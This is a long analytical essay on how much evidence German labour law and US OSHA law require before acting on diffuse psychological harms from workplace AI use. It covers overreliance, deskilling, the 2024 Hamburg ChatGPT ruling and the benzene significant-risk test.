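# Evidentiary thresholds for diffuse psychological harms from everyday AI use

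## What are psychosocial hazards, and why are harms from everyday AI use hard to pin down?

Occupational safety and health law requires employers to protect people from injury and illness that arise from their work. It traditionally focused on physical and chemical hazards such as machines, falls, dust and solvents. In recent decades, lawmakers and safety agencies have paid growing attention to psychosocial hazards, which are features of the design, organisation or management of work, or of relations at work, that can harm mental or physical health. Examples include excessive workload and bullying. Researchers and worker representatives also attribute slowly developing psychological harms to chatbots and AI assistants, which are now ordinary office tools. Courts, regulators and legislatures have to decide how much evidence of these harms justifies action.

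### Hazard, exposure, risk and harm

Safety law depends on distinguishing hazard, exposure, risk and harm. A hazard is something that could cause harm, whether or not it has. Exposure is a person's contact with the hazard, including how much, how often and for how long. Risk combines the likelihood that the hazard will cause harm with the severity of that harm. Harm is the resulting injury or illness.

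Noise is a clear example of how hazard, exposure, risk and harm differ. A loud metal press is a hazard even when nobody is near it. The operator's exposure is the noise that reaches them over a shift, which a sound meter can record. The risk of hearing loss rises with the noise level and the years of exposure, and falls with ear protection. The harm is the hearing loss itself, which a clinician can measure.

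Workload fits the same scheme less comfortably. Suppose an insurance office requires its claims handlers to close more files a day than the hours allow. Beck, Taşkan and colleagues (2022), in *Berücksichtigung psychischer Belastung in der Gefährdungsbeurteilung*, the joint guidance of the German federal government, states and accident insurers, list exactly this as a hazard: a mismatch between the amount, variety and complexity of the work and the time available. The exposure is the months a handler spends under that quota, but no meter reads it, so an assessor falls back on staff surveys, observation and workshops. The possible harms include depression and heart disease, both of which have plenty of other causes. There is also an extra link in the chain. As EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency, explains, a fall from height injures directly, whereas psychosocial hazards probably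 do most of their damage by way of stress. (The line between the two kinds is not clean. The agency's own table of psychosocial factors includes excessive noise.)

In practice, people use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Karimova (2026), in *AI Systems at Work*, a working paper of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, notes that writers often use "psychosocial risk" and "psychosocial hazard" interchangeably. The United Nations makes a more consequential slip in *Let's ensure a healthy psychosocial working environment*, a page for the annual workplace safety day, which states that psychosocial factors become hazards when they harm workers. Beck and colleagues instead count anything that could damage health as a hazard, however unlikely or minor the damage. Anyone who reads "hazard" as "harm that has already happened" has unknowingly set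 a much higher threshold for action.

### Load and strain

German practice distinguishes between two things that people tend to call "stress". *Psychische Belastung*, or psychological load, is all the identifiable outside influences that affect a person psychologically. *Psychische Beanspruchung*, or strain, is the immediate effect of that load within the person, which varies with health, experience, skill and ways of coping. Haufe, a German publisher of professional reference works, traces the distinction to the work scientists Rohmert and Rutenfranz in 1975.

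Load is a neutral term, since the same tight deadline can energize one claims handler and exhaust another. Beck and colleagues list practice, activation and learning alongside fatigue, monotony and stress as possible short-term results, and they consider work without any psychological load neither conceivable nor desirable. Rau (2022), in *Grenzwertdiskussion*, recalls that workplace safety practitioners at first confused load with strain or equated it with mental disorder.

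German employers are legally required to assess the load but not the strain, as Haufe points out. Beck, Berger and colleagues (2017) likewise write in *Empfehlungen zur Umsetzung der Gefährdungsbeurteilung psychischer Belastung*, an earlier edition of the joint guidance, that the assessment examines the work, not the workers' mental state. The duty therefore applies even if no worker is ill.

In principle, this scheme covers AI. The 2022 guidance counts it as work equipment and includes poorly designed interaction between people and AI among the conditions that indicate a hazard. But most complaints about AI describe the user's state of mind or abilities, such as misplaced confidence, an attachment to the AI or a fading skill. An assessor has to trace these to features of the work, for example a quota that leaves no time to check the AI's output or a division of tasks that leaves workers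 no chance to practise the skill.

### Overreliance, deskilling and emotional dependence

Overreliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, or that the user should have checked. For example, a claims handler asks an assistant to summarise a policy, the summary omits an exclusion, and the handler approves the claim without opening the policy. Research reviewed in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats overreliance as a behaviour, usually unintended, that is distinct from the feeling of trust. A handler who distrusts the assistant but has forty files to close may still overrely on it.

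Definitions of overreliance differ in scope. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines it only as accepting incorrect advice, and defines under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. On that definition, a log showing that staff accept 95% of the assistant's suggestions does not show overreliance until someone checks how many of the suggestions were right. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also includes handing a decision to AI when that is inappropriate. The difference matters for prevention. A safety inspector would want to catch a handler who never opens the policy, but the narrower definition excludes that handler if the suggestions they accepted have all been correct so far.

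Deskilling happens when people lose a skill because AI now does the task for them. For example, a handler who has written reasoned refusal letters for ten years lets the assistant draft them for one year, then struggles when the system is down. A trainee who never learned to write such letters has failed to acquire the skill rather than lost it, which is harder to detect because there is no earlier performance to compare against.

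It is unclear whether deskilling is a hazard or a harm. Karimova classifies it under job content, next to the under-use of skills, and EU-OSHA links it to fear of job loss, which it links in turn to anxiety, burnout and depression. In that account, deskilling is the hazard and illness is the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) discusses the decline of cognitive skills as a threat to personal autonomy, which makes the loss of skill itself the harm. A statute that protects health covers illness caused by deskilling more easily than it covers the loss of skill itself.

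Emotional dependence is attachment to an AI system that is strong enough to cause distress when the system is unavailable or to displace relationships with people. Bengio and colleagues describe it more clinically, as involving intense craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. In the office, it might begin with a handler asking the assistant to soften emails to a difficult manager. Months later, the handler confides in it daily, has stopped eating lunch with colleagues, and is distraught when the firm switches to another product. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which people unintentionally formed relationships with systems they were using for productivity.

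Some sources group these harms together. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, puts overreliance, unsafe use and emotional dependence in a single category. That may be enough for ranking concerns, but it helps little in choosing a protective measure. Having a second person check outgoing letters would catch the omitted exclusion but would not help the handler who eats alone.

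### What makes these harms diffuse

A diffuse harm is small or slow for most people, spread over many, and hard to trace to one cause in any one person. Harm from workload is already partly diffuse in this sense. *Long hours, stress and harassment are causing hundreds of thousands of early deaths* (UN News, 2026) reports an ILO estimate of more than 840,000 deaths a year from conditions associated with job strain, long hours, job insecurity, bullying and similar factors. The ILO's researchers combined the global prevalence of each factor with findings on how much it raises the likelihood of serious illness, then applied the result to mortality data. Individual death certificates would not show which deaths belong to that total.

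With AI, the numbers are smaller and the links weaker. Bengio and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment. If the share were the same among office staff, which is a guess, a firm of 200 would probably have no such employee. Across the roughly 700 million weekly users implied by the report's other figures, the same share is about a million people. An average also doesn't show whether everyone changes slightly or a few people change a lot, and the two cases call for different measures.

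Harms that develop slowly are even harder to pin down. One anonymous respondent in the expert survey wrote that overreliance "evolves silently and becomes self-reinforcing". This is a plausible opinion, but few long-term studies exist to test it, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell a short-term adjustment to a new tool from a lasting change. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the existing evidence on individual and collective effects as snapshots that miss "the cumulative trajectory". Hearing loss also develops slowly, but a metal press makes much the same noise for twenty years, while a five-year study of a chatbot would report on a product that its users had long since replaced.

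These harms also lack a diagnosis. Doctors can diagnose depression, but they have no recognised test for a claims handler's loss of drafting skill or habit of not checking AI output. The UN panel records that the term "AI psychosis" has entered clinical discussion, but it refers to a condition much rarer and more acute than the harms at issue here. Bengio and colleagues find no clear evidence that chatbot use causes any particular mental health condition, and they point to studies in which existing vulnerabilities lead people to use AI more. Heavy use by an unhappy employee could therefore be a symptom of the unhappiness, a cause of it or both. Without a diagnosis, there are also few sick notes or compensation claims, which are one of the warning signs safety authorities usually rely on.

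People choose to use AI because it is convenient, unlike noise, which nobody asks for. Bengio and colleagues observe that forcing people to do tasks without AI would reduce its benefits and run against users' own incentives. An employer can fairly say that staff wanted the tool, but their choice may not be very free. Once the daily quota is based on everyone drafting with the assistant, the handler who prefers to write alone falls behind.

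Finally, the tool that may cause harm also has benefits. An employer can pay for a quieter press without making the operator's job worse, but removing the assistant would give the handler back the repetitive work. EU-OSHA describes how task-allocation software can even out workloads in one firm and intensify work in another. The *Preliminary Report* says chatbots reduce loneliness in the short term about as well as human contact does, but it also warns of dependency. A study could therefore find no effect, or a benefit, on average even though some workers are getting worse.

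### Three decisions that need different amounts of evidence

People often argue about whether the evidence on AI is good enough without specifying what decision it needs to support. In the insurance office, there are at least three possible decisions.

The mildest is to require the employer to assess the risks. A risk assessment is the employer's documented process of identifying hazards, judging the risks and choosing measures. Germany's Occupational Safety and Health Act requires one of every employer, and since 2013 its text has expressly covered psychological load. The possibility of harm is enough for a hazard to be considered. Beck and colleagues list new equipment, a cluster of complaints and new scientific findings among the reasons to update an existing assessment. If the worry about the assistant is groundless, the firm has lost some time in meetings and the cost of a survey, so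 a plausible mechanism and a few decent studies should be enough to require an assessment.

Requiring protective measures in one workplace takes more evidence, mostly of a different kind. The decision-maker has to know how these handlers use this assistant and whether existing precautions are sufficient. The German guidance calls for a judgement that is based on facts, follows a traceable method and takes account of established scientific findings. A works council, the elected body that represents employees in a German workplace, also has a right of co-determination over health protection, so it can block a measure until it agrees or a conciliation board decides. According to Haufe, that right is especially important in choosing the assessment method and defining what counts as a hazard. Local evidence can be strong even where the general science is weak. If a check of fifty approved claims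 reveals an overlooked exclusion in six of them, the firm has reason to change its procedure, regardless of the wider research on overreliance.

A general rule, such as a cap on hours of AI-assisted work, needs the strongest evidence. It applies to thousands of workplaces with different tasks, tools and staff, so regulators need to know that the effect holds across them, roughly how much use causes it, and that the rule won't harm workers more than it helps them. This is hard to establish when even ordinary workload has no exposure limit, a set level above which an employer must act. But evidence too weak to justify a cap may still be enough to justify an assessment, so objections to a cap don't by themselves rule out an assessment.

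Both Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may be useless or harmful, but by the time the science is settled it may be too late to act. The law handles this in two broad ways. Under a concrete-hazard standard, protective measures can become compulsory only once someone has established a specific hazard, and a Hamburg court found none in the use of ChatGPT at work. Under a precautionary standard, measures can become compulsory while scientists are still uncertain whether, or how far, harm occurs.

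## Why did a German court find no concrete hazard in the use of ChatGPT at work?

A global manufacturer of medical technology at first banned ChatGPT, then let its staff use it under guidelines posted on its intranet. Its works council wanted the tool blocked until the two sides had negotiated an agreement on AI, and asked the Hamburg Labour Court for an injunction. The court refused on 16 January 2024 (case 24 BVGa 1/24). The council had argued, among other things, that AI put psychological stress on employees, which would have given it a right of co-determination over health protection. The court rejected this argument because the council had not shown a concrete hazard to these employees. It did not need to decide whether chatbots are good or bad for mental health, and nothing in the lawyers' reports of the case suggests that it tried.

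### What the employer allowed and what the works council wanted

Two lawyers, Fingerle and Schubert (2024), give the fullest account of the facts. The employer's guidelines included the line "Let's use generative AI as a new tool to support our work," but nobody had to use it. Employees who did so opened a private account with the provider, paid for it themselves and used the tool through a web browser. The company installed no AI software and supplied no accounts, so it didn't know who had signed up, when they used the tool or what they typed into it. Buschmann and Klee mention the earlier ban in *Künstliche Intelligenz als Herausforderung für das Arbeitsrecht*, a conference report that covers a talk on the case by Olaf Möllenkamp, a labour judge in Lübeck.

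On 18 December 2023, the council emailed the employer. It demanded that the company block ChatGPT and similar programs, forbid AI tools until there was a works agreement on AI, and take the guidelines off the intranet. The employer refused, and the council applied for an interim injunction. (According to Schulke and Papke, in *Germany*, the applicant was the group works council, which represents employees across a group of companies.)

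The works council relied on three items in section 87(1) of the Works Constitution Act, which lists the matters an employer cannot settle without the council's consent. Item 1 covers order and conduct in the workplace. According to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council into action?*, the court regarded ChatGPT as a work tool and the guidelines as instructions on how to do the work, which an employer may give alone. Item 6 covers technical equipment for monitoring staff. The employer had no access to the ChatGPT accounts, so it could not monitor anyone through them. A duty to disclose AI-assisted results did not change this, because the employee would make the disclosure, not the software. Browser logs could show who had visited ChatGPT, but the employer and the council already had an agreement on browsers.

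Item 7 covers health protection, and the lawyers' short summaries of this point differ slightly. Fingerle and Schubert write that the council submitted no information about a specific risk to employees. Employment Law Worldview reports that no concrete threat to mental health was identifiable, and Schulke and Papke that there was no concrete risk in the case. Fingerle and Schubert describe a gap in the council's submissions, which another council could fill. The other wordings sound more like a finding about the workplace, although a court that receives no evidence of a hazard will find none. The court's own words can be found in the law reports at NZA-RR 2024, page 137, as cited by Zöllner (2024) in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung im Hochschul- und Wissenschaftsbetrieb*.

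The court did remind the employer of section 90 of the same Act, which expressly mentions AI and entitles a works council to information and consultation before the employer introduces it. But section 90 gives no veto, so a breach of it could not have supported the injunction. The section may still help works councils in practice. Möllenkamp told the conference that an employer cannot excuse a failure to inform the council by saying that the provider won't explain how its AI works. He thought the provider's silence might even be an obstacle to introducing the tool.

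### How far the ruling reaches

Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), a law firm's newsletter, describes the ruling as the first by a court on co-determination over rules for AI as a work tool. The ruling drew much of its attention for that reason. Its legal weight is modest because it comes from a court of first instance, whose view does not bind other courts. Schulke and Papke leave open whether other courts will follow it.

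The ruling also came from interim proceedings. The court ruled 29 days after the council's email, with Christmas in between, which left too little time to survey a workforce or observe how people use a new tool. But applicants in such proceedings only have to make their facts credible, not prove them in full. Sworn statements from a few employees about how the tool had affected their workload would at least have given the court something to assess. Interim cases like this also end at the regional labour court, so this one could not have reached the Federal Labour Court, Germany's highest court for employment disputes.

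The case involved private accounts, and Loschelder warns employers not to read the decision as a licence to introduce any kind of AI without the works council. The other firms give much the same warning. They are mostly concerned about monitoring, though, which does not directly help a claim about health. If a company supplies the accounts, it can usually see how staff use them, and item 6 may then apply as it does to Microsoft's office software.

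Company accounts could still matter to a health claim for other reasons. An employee can close a private account opened out of curiosity, but an assistant that the employer supplies and builds into the daily quota is part of how the employer has organised the work, so it clearly belongs in a risk assessment. Company accounts would also produce records of use. In Hamburg, the monitoring claim failed because the employer did not have this information. That must have weakened the health claim too, since nobody could say how many employees used ChatGPT or for how long.

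German labour lawyers disagree about whether item 7 suits AI. At the October 2024 conference, the law professor Lena Rudkowski called applying it to AI at least questionable, though she acknowledged that many people propose doing so. Buschmann and Klee do not record her reasons. The Federal Labour Court's case law gives some idea of why applying item 7 is difficult, but it is also more favourable to works councils than the Hamburg result suggests.

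### A concrete hazard is enough, without a concrete danger

The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht, or BAG) set out the current test in *Mitbestimmung beim Gesundheitsschutz* (2017), its decision of 28 March 2017 in case 1 ABR 25/15. In a dispute at a branch of a textile retailer, the employer and the works council had agreed to send every health topic in the shop to a conciliation board. Such a board has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, and its decision replaces an agreement when the two sides can't reach one. In January 2014, the board issued a list of "acute" measures. Staff could stand for at most four hours a shift. The temperature had to stay between 19 and 26 degrees while people dressed the shop windows. The office needed a computer no louder than 23 decibels when idle, and each floor needed a rolling toolbox with a handle about 82 centimetres high.

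The employer argued that the shop presented no immediate danger to health, so the board had no power to impose any of this. The works council replied that a mere hazard was enough and that the board had identified the hazards itself. The court accepted the first part of the council's reply and rejected the second, and the whole list fell. (It would have fallen anyway, because "all health topics" was too vague a mandate for the board.)

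German law distinguishes danger (*Gefahr*) from hazard (*Gefährdung*). A danger normally means that harm is sufficiently likely if nobody intervenes, while a hazard requires only that harm is possible. Under a danger test, the shop's works council would have had to show that staff were likely to develop, say, back or vein problems from standing at the till. Under the hazard test, a proper assessment would only have needed to record that the job involves long periods of standing, what harm could result and how likely that harm is.

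The court derived this test from the structure of the statutes. A works council has a say under item 7 when a safety law obliges the employer to act but does not specify how. Section 3(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act is an extremely broad law of this kind, requiring employers to take whatever safety measures are necessary. If this clause alone were enough, a council could force negotiations over almost anything that might be good for health. The court objected that this would make two provisions of the Works Constitution Act largely redundant. Section 88 provides for voluntary health agreements, and Section 91 lets a council demand relief when a change at work places a special burden on employees and obviously contradicts established findings on how to design work for people.

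In the 1990s, the court had required a "concrete danger to health" under similarly broad clauses. In 2017, it held that section 3(1) requires less. Employers have to take "necessary" measures, and section 5 of the same Act requires them to use a risk assessment to determine which measures are necessary. The court therefore tied the right to concrete hazards that are either already established or identified in the assessment. It also abandoned anything in its 2012 case law that conflicted with this view.

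There is also a practical argument for this. An employer can't choose a sensible measure, or later check whether it worked, without knowing what the measure is supposed to prevent. The toolbox handle, for example, may have been at a good height, but no one had recorded what problem that height solved.

For AI, this means that a works council does not need proof that the tool has made anyone ill, but it does need more than a statement that AI can be stressful. In later decisions, the court has required the nature and extent of the hazard to be clear. For an AI assistant, that would mean something like "claims handlers have two minutes to check each letter the assistant drafts, and answer personally for mistakes". The English summaries of the Hamburg case use the words "threat" and "risk", which could translate either German term. If the Hamburg judges required a danger, they asked for more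 than the 2017 test allows.

### Assess first, then choose the measures

The 2017 decision built on a ruling from 2004, case 1 ABR 13/03, in which the Federal Labour Court gave works councils a say in how an employer carries out its risk assessment. The court spelled out the full order of events on 19 November 2019 in case 1 ABR 22/18, the BAG's *Einigungsstellenspruch* (2019). If the two sides disagree about whether work endangers employees, they have to proceed as follows:

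1. The employer and the works council agree on the method. They settle which jobs are similar enough to assess together, how to detect and grade hazards, and how to judge whether action is urgent. If they can't agree, the conciliation board decides.
2. The employer carries out the assessment. It traces each hazard to its source and rates the severity of the possible harm and the likelihood that it will occur. It also has to say whether protective measures are necessary.
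3. If they are, the employer must take them. Where several measures would work, the works council has a right of co-determination over which one to use.
4. The employer checks whether the measure has worked, and the council has a say in how it does so.

The parties can go straight to choosing measures only if the hazard is already beyond dispute. The conciliation board can settle the assessment method and later choose between measures, but it can't carry out the assessment itself. According to the court, this is because the Act makes the employer responsible for the assessment, and the employer can't delegate that duty to the board. The board may hire experts to advise it on methods, but not to find out whether a hazard exists.

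This point decided the 2019 case. A clinic for spine and joint patients had been arguing with its works council about minimum nursing levels since 2013. The conciliation board brought in an ergonomist, who reported on two wards. He wrote a second report in 2014, and another expert wrote a third in 2016. The board then fixed the number of nurses for each ward and shift, but the court struck the plan down. The board itself had commissioned the first and third reports to investigate the hazard. The clinic and the works council had agreed on the 2014 study and its method of observation and interviews, but they had not agreed which kinds of hazard the expert should look for, or that he should rate their likelihood, severity and urgency.

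The Federal Labour Court did side with the works council on one point of principle, rejecting the lower court's view that staffing plans lie outside health protection altogether. A council that follows the steps can therefore seek measures as far-reaching as staffing plans. In an office that uses AI, it could presumably also seek a lower quota for staff who have to check the AI's work.

A case from a Hamburg hospital, decided by the Federal Labour Court (BAG) on 7 December 2021, shows that even extensive evidence can fall short (*Mitbestimmung des Betriebsrats beim Arbeits- und Gesundheitsschutz*, 2021, 1 ABR 25/20). In 2009, a firm surveyed and interviewed the hospital's paediatricians for the employer. They rated the suitability of their workload at 1.5 on average, and the firm classed anything below 2.5 as strongly negative. A professor advised the conciliation board in 2010 that such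 scores indicated a health hazard. The two sides agreed on some measures in 2011, but the works council still wanted more doctors. Three more expert reports followed between 2015 and 2017, one of them titled as a risk assessment of psychological load. After about 30 sessions, the board ordered the hospital to employ one full-time doctor for every 3.07 beds in general paediatrics and every 1.5 beds in neonatal and intensive care, with at least six doctors in each.

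The court found that none of this was a valid assessment. Nobody had agreed that the 2009 survey should rate the severity and likelihood of harm, and a works agreement of January 2010 treated questionnaires as a rough first analysis that needed a more detailed follow-up. The professor had interpreted other people's data without examining the working conditions. The last three reports did not follow a method that both sides had fully agreed in advance or that the board had set. By 2018, the survey was also out of date because the hospital had reorganised the department, its staff had changed and the 2011 measures had come into effect.

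The court never decided whether the doctors' workload was safe. The German standard depends only partly on the strength of the scientific evidence, and a thin survey that follows an agreed method could help a works council more than four expert opinions that don't. There is a case for this approach because agreeing on the method beforehand is meant to prevent later disputes about it, and a fixed ratio of doctors to beds is expensive to impose on the basis of disputed findings. But even if a hospital had had a serious problem for the whole nine years between the survey and the board's order, the law would still have treated the hazard as unproven.

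### Does a works council need an assessment before it can demand one?

The test looks circular. The works council must show a hazard to win protective measures, but to show one it usually needs a risk assessment, which the employer carries out. An employer that would rather not find a hazard could leave AI out of its assessment and then correctly say that nobody has established one.

Under the 2019 decision, the requirement of a concrete hazard applies to protective measures under section 3 but not to the assessment under section 5, which is a separate legal duty and gives the works council a separate right of co-determination. If the employer denies that there is a hazard, that disagreement is the reason to assess. The council does not have to prove the hazard at this stage. It can demand negotiations on the assessment method and, if these fail, go to the conciliation board, which can impose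 a method.

On this view, the Hamburg works council was wrong to start by asking for a ban, the most drastic measure available, before anyone had assessed the hazards. No request for an assessment appears in the law firms' summaries. Under the Federal Labour Court's reasoning, such a request would have been much harder to refuse, though it would not have removed ChatGPT from the company's browsers in January 2024.

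The law therefore offers a way out of the circle, but it is slow. The dispute at the spine clinic ran for more than six years and ended with the court telling the parties that the first step was still missing. In the meantime, the employees keep working under the disputed conditions. The court has made clear that item 7 is not meant for emergencies. In urgent cases, the Act leaves it to the safety authorities to order a remedy.

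The employer also remains in charge of the assessment once the method is fixed, so a works council has to get the important questions into the method at the beginning. An outside expert can help with this. Möllenkamp pointed out that the Works Constitution Act now treats an expert as necessary whenever a works council has to evaluate AI, so the council doesn't have to argue that it needs one. The legislature estimated the cost at €833, but he said real bills regularly exceed that.

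Private accounts make use hard to assess even on this route. An assessor can observe a till or count the beds on a ward, but an employer that has set things up so that it can't see who uses ChatGPT will have to ask its staff. They may not want to say, particularly if they pay for the tool themselves and like it.

### Would the claim fare better now?

The Hamburg council had little German literature on AI and psychological load to cite. A council today could cite two reviews from the statutory accident insurers, which cover workplace injuries and advise firms on prevention. In June, their umbrella association, the DGUV, published *Psychische Belastung durch den Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz bei der Arbeit* (2026), a two-page summary of a literature analysis. In July, VBG, the insurer for administrative and office work, published a much longer report by the psychologists Langer and Kluge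 (2026), *Auswirkungen von Künstlicher Intelligenz auf psychische Belastung in der Arbeitswelt*.

The DGUV sorts the effects of AI under six aspects of work, including the task itself, working time and social relations. AI can take over dull, dirty or dangerous jobs and filter information for people overloaded with it. It can also limit people's decisions, for example when a recruiter sees only the applicants the software has selected. Performance rankings may lead staff to skip breaks, and couriers who get their orders from an app may rarely meet a colleague.

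The DGUV's summary would be of limited use as evidence in a case like Hamburg's. Most of its negative examples concern software that selects, schedules or measures people, rather than an employee asking ChatGPT to tidy up a report. It doesn't mention overreliance, deskilling or emotional dependence. It also names no research gaps, so a reader can't tell which of its warnings rest on many studies and which on a few.

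A longer article by two DGUV researchers, Christina Heitmann and Marlen Cosmar, is more useful to a works council. In *Psychische Belastung durch Künstliche Intelligenz in der Arbeitswelt* (DGUV forum, 2026), they recommend assessing working conditions, including psychological load, as soon as a firm introduces AI. They also advise firms to consider doing without AI where its benefits don't outweigh the risks or where good design isn't possible. But they say that not every AI application involves every kind of load, and that the effect depends on how well the employer has designed the work.

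Langer and Kluge's work is closest to the Hamburg facts because it focuses on the generative AI that has spread through offices since the end of 2022. They describe how staff may end up checking machine-written drafts, which takes constant vigilance, while remaining responsible for results they can barely trace. Expectations may rise faster than productivity, and short-term relief may later give way to overload and the loss of skills that people no longer practise. They also list widespread informal use among the features that make this generation of AI new, and the Hamburg employer had permitted roughly that kind of use.

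An employer's lawyer would find plenty to quote in the same report. Its central idea is ambivalence: AI can be a resource and a strain on almost every dimension at once. The report also cites an OECD survey of workers who use AI in manufacturing and finance, in which four out of five said that it had improved their performance and three out of five that they enjoyed their work more. The authors list what research still lacks:

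- validated instruments that measure both the strains and the benefits of AI at work
- long-term panel studies that separate short-run from long-run effects in different occupations
- systematic collections of good practice
- comparisons between industries and between groups of workers

These reviews would therefore be of little help to a works council that again sought a ban as its first step. According to both insurers' publications, the effect of AI depends on local conditions, which neither publication can establish for a particular company. The Federal Labour Court considers how severe the possible harm is and how likely it is in the jobs concerned. A review might support the claim that checking AI output is tiring, but it can't show that these employees check a lot of it or lack the time to do so. A survey of the hospital's own paediatricians was not enough in 2021, so a literature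 review probably wouldn't be either.

General research can help in a local dispute. An assessor dealing with noise, for example, measures the level and relies on established science for the rest. Much of the equivalent science is missing for AI. The gaps also weaken a claim under section 91. Such a claim would spare the council the dispute over a risk assessment, but it requires an obvious conflict with established findings, and few findings on office chatbots are established in that sense.

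The reviews support a demand for an assessment much more strongly. Langer and Kluge recommend that employers adapt their assessment of psychological load to AI, and an employer would struggle to call the topic far-fetched when its own accident insurer has published a report on it. A works council could have made this demand in 2024 without these publications, which mainly make it easier to argue about what the assessment should include.

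The Federal Labour Court rejected a nine-year-old hospital survey partly because the work had changed. Langer and Kluge list rapid updates among the characteristics of current AI, so an assessment of a chatbot could be out of date within a year or two. That would let an employer challenge old findings and a works council insist on new ones.

In the insurance office from the previous section, a council that had learned from these cases would leave the assistant running and negotiate the assessment method. It could ask the assessor to time how long handlers have for each letter, check a sample of approved claims for missed exclusions, and find out which tasks trainees still do unaided. There is no validated questionnaire for AI, which would make the negotiations harder, although the court has never required one. The handler who confides in the assistant every day would be the hardest to cover.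 But the assessor could at least record whether handlers now ask the assistant for help instead of their colleagues, because social relations at work are one of the six aspects in the DGUV review.

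## What must a United States regulator prove before it acts?

The Hamburg works council lost because it could not point to a concrete hazard in one company. American employees have no body with a comparable veto, so most of the burden of proof falls on the Department of Labor's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which is unrelated to EU-OSHA. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, OSHA can cite an individual employer under the general duty clause if there is a recognised hazard that is likely to cause death or serious physical harm. It can also issue a standard, a rule that binds every employer within its scope, but it must first find a significant risk. Neither requirement suits harms that are mostly mental and small for each person.

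### Citing a single employer

The general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Act, obliges employers to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are "causing or are likely to cause death or serious physical harm". OSHA uses it where no standard covers the hazard. If the employer contests the citation, the case goes to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, where the government has to prove four things. The Commission listed them in a 1997 case against the bakery company Pepperidge Farm, which Open Casebook's *OSHA Special Problems I* reproduces:

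1. A condition or activity in the workplace presented a hazard to employees.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was causing, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm.
4. Feasible means existed to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

Pepperidge Farm is a useful case for AI because the harm developed slowly and had many possible causes. Workers on the company's biscuit line in Pennsylvania rapidly dropped paper cups from a stack with one hand and filled them with cookies with the other. A substantial number developed carpal tunnel syndrome, a nerve disorder of the wrist that also affects people who have never worked on a production line. The Commission found that such jobs could be "a substantial contributing factor", based on published studies, a comparison with injury rates elsewhere and the company's own medical records. It did not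 require proof that the job alone had injured each worker.

The government still lost this part of the case, on the fourth point. Pepperidge Farm had already taken some measures, and the government could not show that the further steps it wanted were feasible and so clearly effective that the company should have taken them. The hearing had lasted 62 days, and the decision came almost nine years after the inspection. (The government did win on heavy lifting, where employees had gone on handling 100-pound bags of sugar despite years of warnings.)

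A case against the insurance office in the earlier sections would be harder still, mainly because the harm must be "physical". A handler who can no longer draft a refusal letter has suffered no physical harm, and neither has one who is distraught at losing a chatbot. Depression might count if it was likely to end in suicide or heart disease, but the government would then have to prove that link too.

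The recognition requirement is awkward too, because an employer that surveys its staff about the assistant creates evidence that it knew of a problem. The Commission has been reluctant to base a case on voluntary safety work alone, since that would discourage employers from doing any. Still, an American employer that never surveys its staff is in a safer position than a German one, which must assess psychological load whether or not it suspects a problem.

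### One in a billion and one in a thousand

Standards are not limited by the word "physical", but they raise the question of how large a risk must be to justify one. Section 3(8) of the Act defines a standard as a rule "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". The current interpretation of those words comes from a Supreme Court case about benzene, a chemical in motor fuel and many industrial products that causes leukaemia at high exposures.

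In 1978, OSHA cut the permitted concentration of benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. The agency reasoned that because benzene causes cancer and industry had not proved any level safe, it had to treat any exposure as a risk and set the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet. There was little evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or less. A study by Dow Chemical had found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 would have been expected. But the three had probably also worked with other carcinogens, and Dow found no leukaemia deaths among workers with much heavier exposure. OSHA estimated that equipment would cost about $266 million and that the rule would reduce exposure for about 35,000 people.

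The Court struck the limit down in *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. Justice Stevens (1980) wrote the plurality opinion, which is the leading opinion when no single line of reasoning wins a majority. He held that before OSHA issues any permanent standard, it must find that a significant risk exists and that the standard would reduce it. He argued that "safe" does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. The agency bears the burden of showing that a significant risk of material health impairment is "at least more likely than not".

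Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be a significant risk. If regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. He left OSHA to judge the risks in between. The agency has since settled near the upper figure, and in its proposal for an ergonomics rule, OSHA (1999) said it generally treats one extra death per 1,000 workers over a 45-year working life as clearly significant.

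"More likely than not" describes how confident the agency must be that a risk exists, not how large the risk is. An agency that is 51% sure of a one-in-a-thousand risk of death has, in principle, proved enough to act.

The plurality's test is therefore less demanding than supporters of regulation might think. Stevens wrote that OSHA needs nothing approaching scientific certainty, does not have to wait for deaths, and may lean towards overprotection when reputable scientific opinion supports its assumptions. OSHA lost because it had not made the required finding. An industry witness had estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over 45 years, that is at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000, which is half of OSHA's later benchmark but far above one in a billion. OSHA could have argued that this risk was significant. Instead,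 it rejected the estimate and relied on its policy that no level of exposure is safe.

The authority for this is a little shaky, because only three of the nine justices signed the part of the opinion that contains the burden of proof and the two extremes. Justice Powell joined most of the rest, Justice Rehnquist agreed only with the result, and four justices dissented. OSHA still treats significant risk as a condition of every standard.

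### What happens once a risk is significant

A year later, the cotton industry challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes a disabling lung disease called byssinosis. The dispute was mainly about cost. The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Mfrs. Inst. v. Donovan* records OSHA's estimate that compliance would cost the industry $656.5 million. The industry wanted OSHA to show that the limit's benefits justified that cost.

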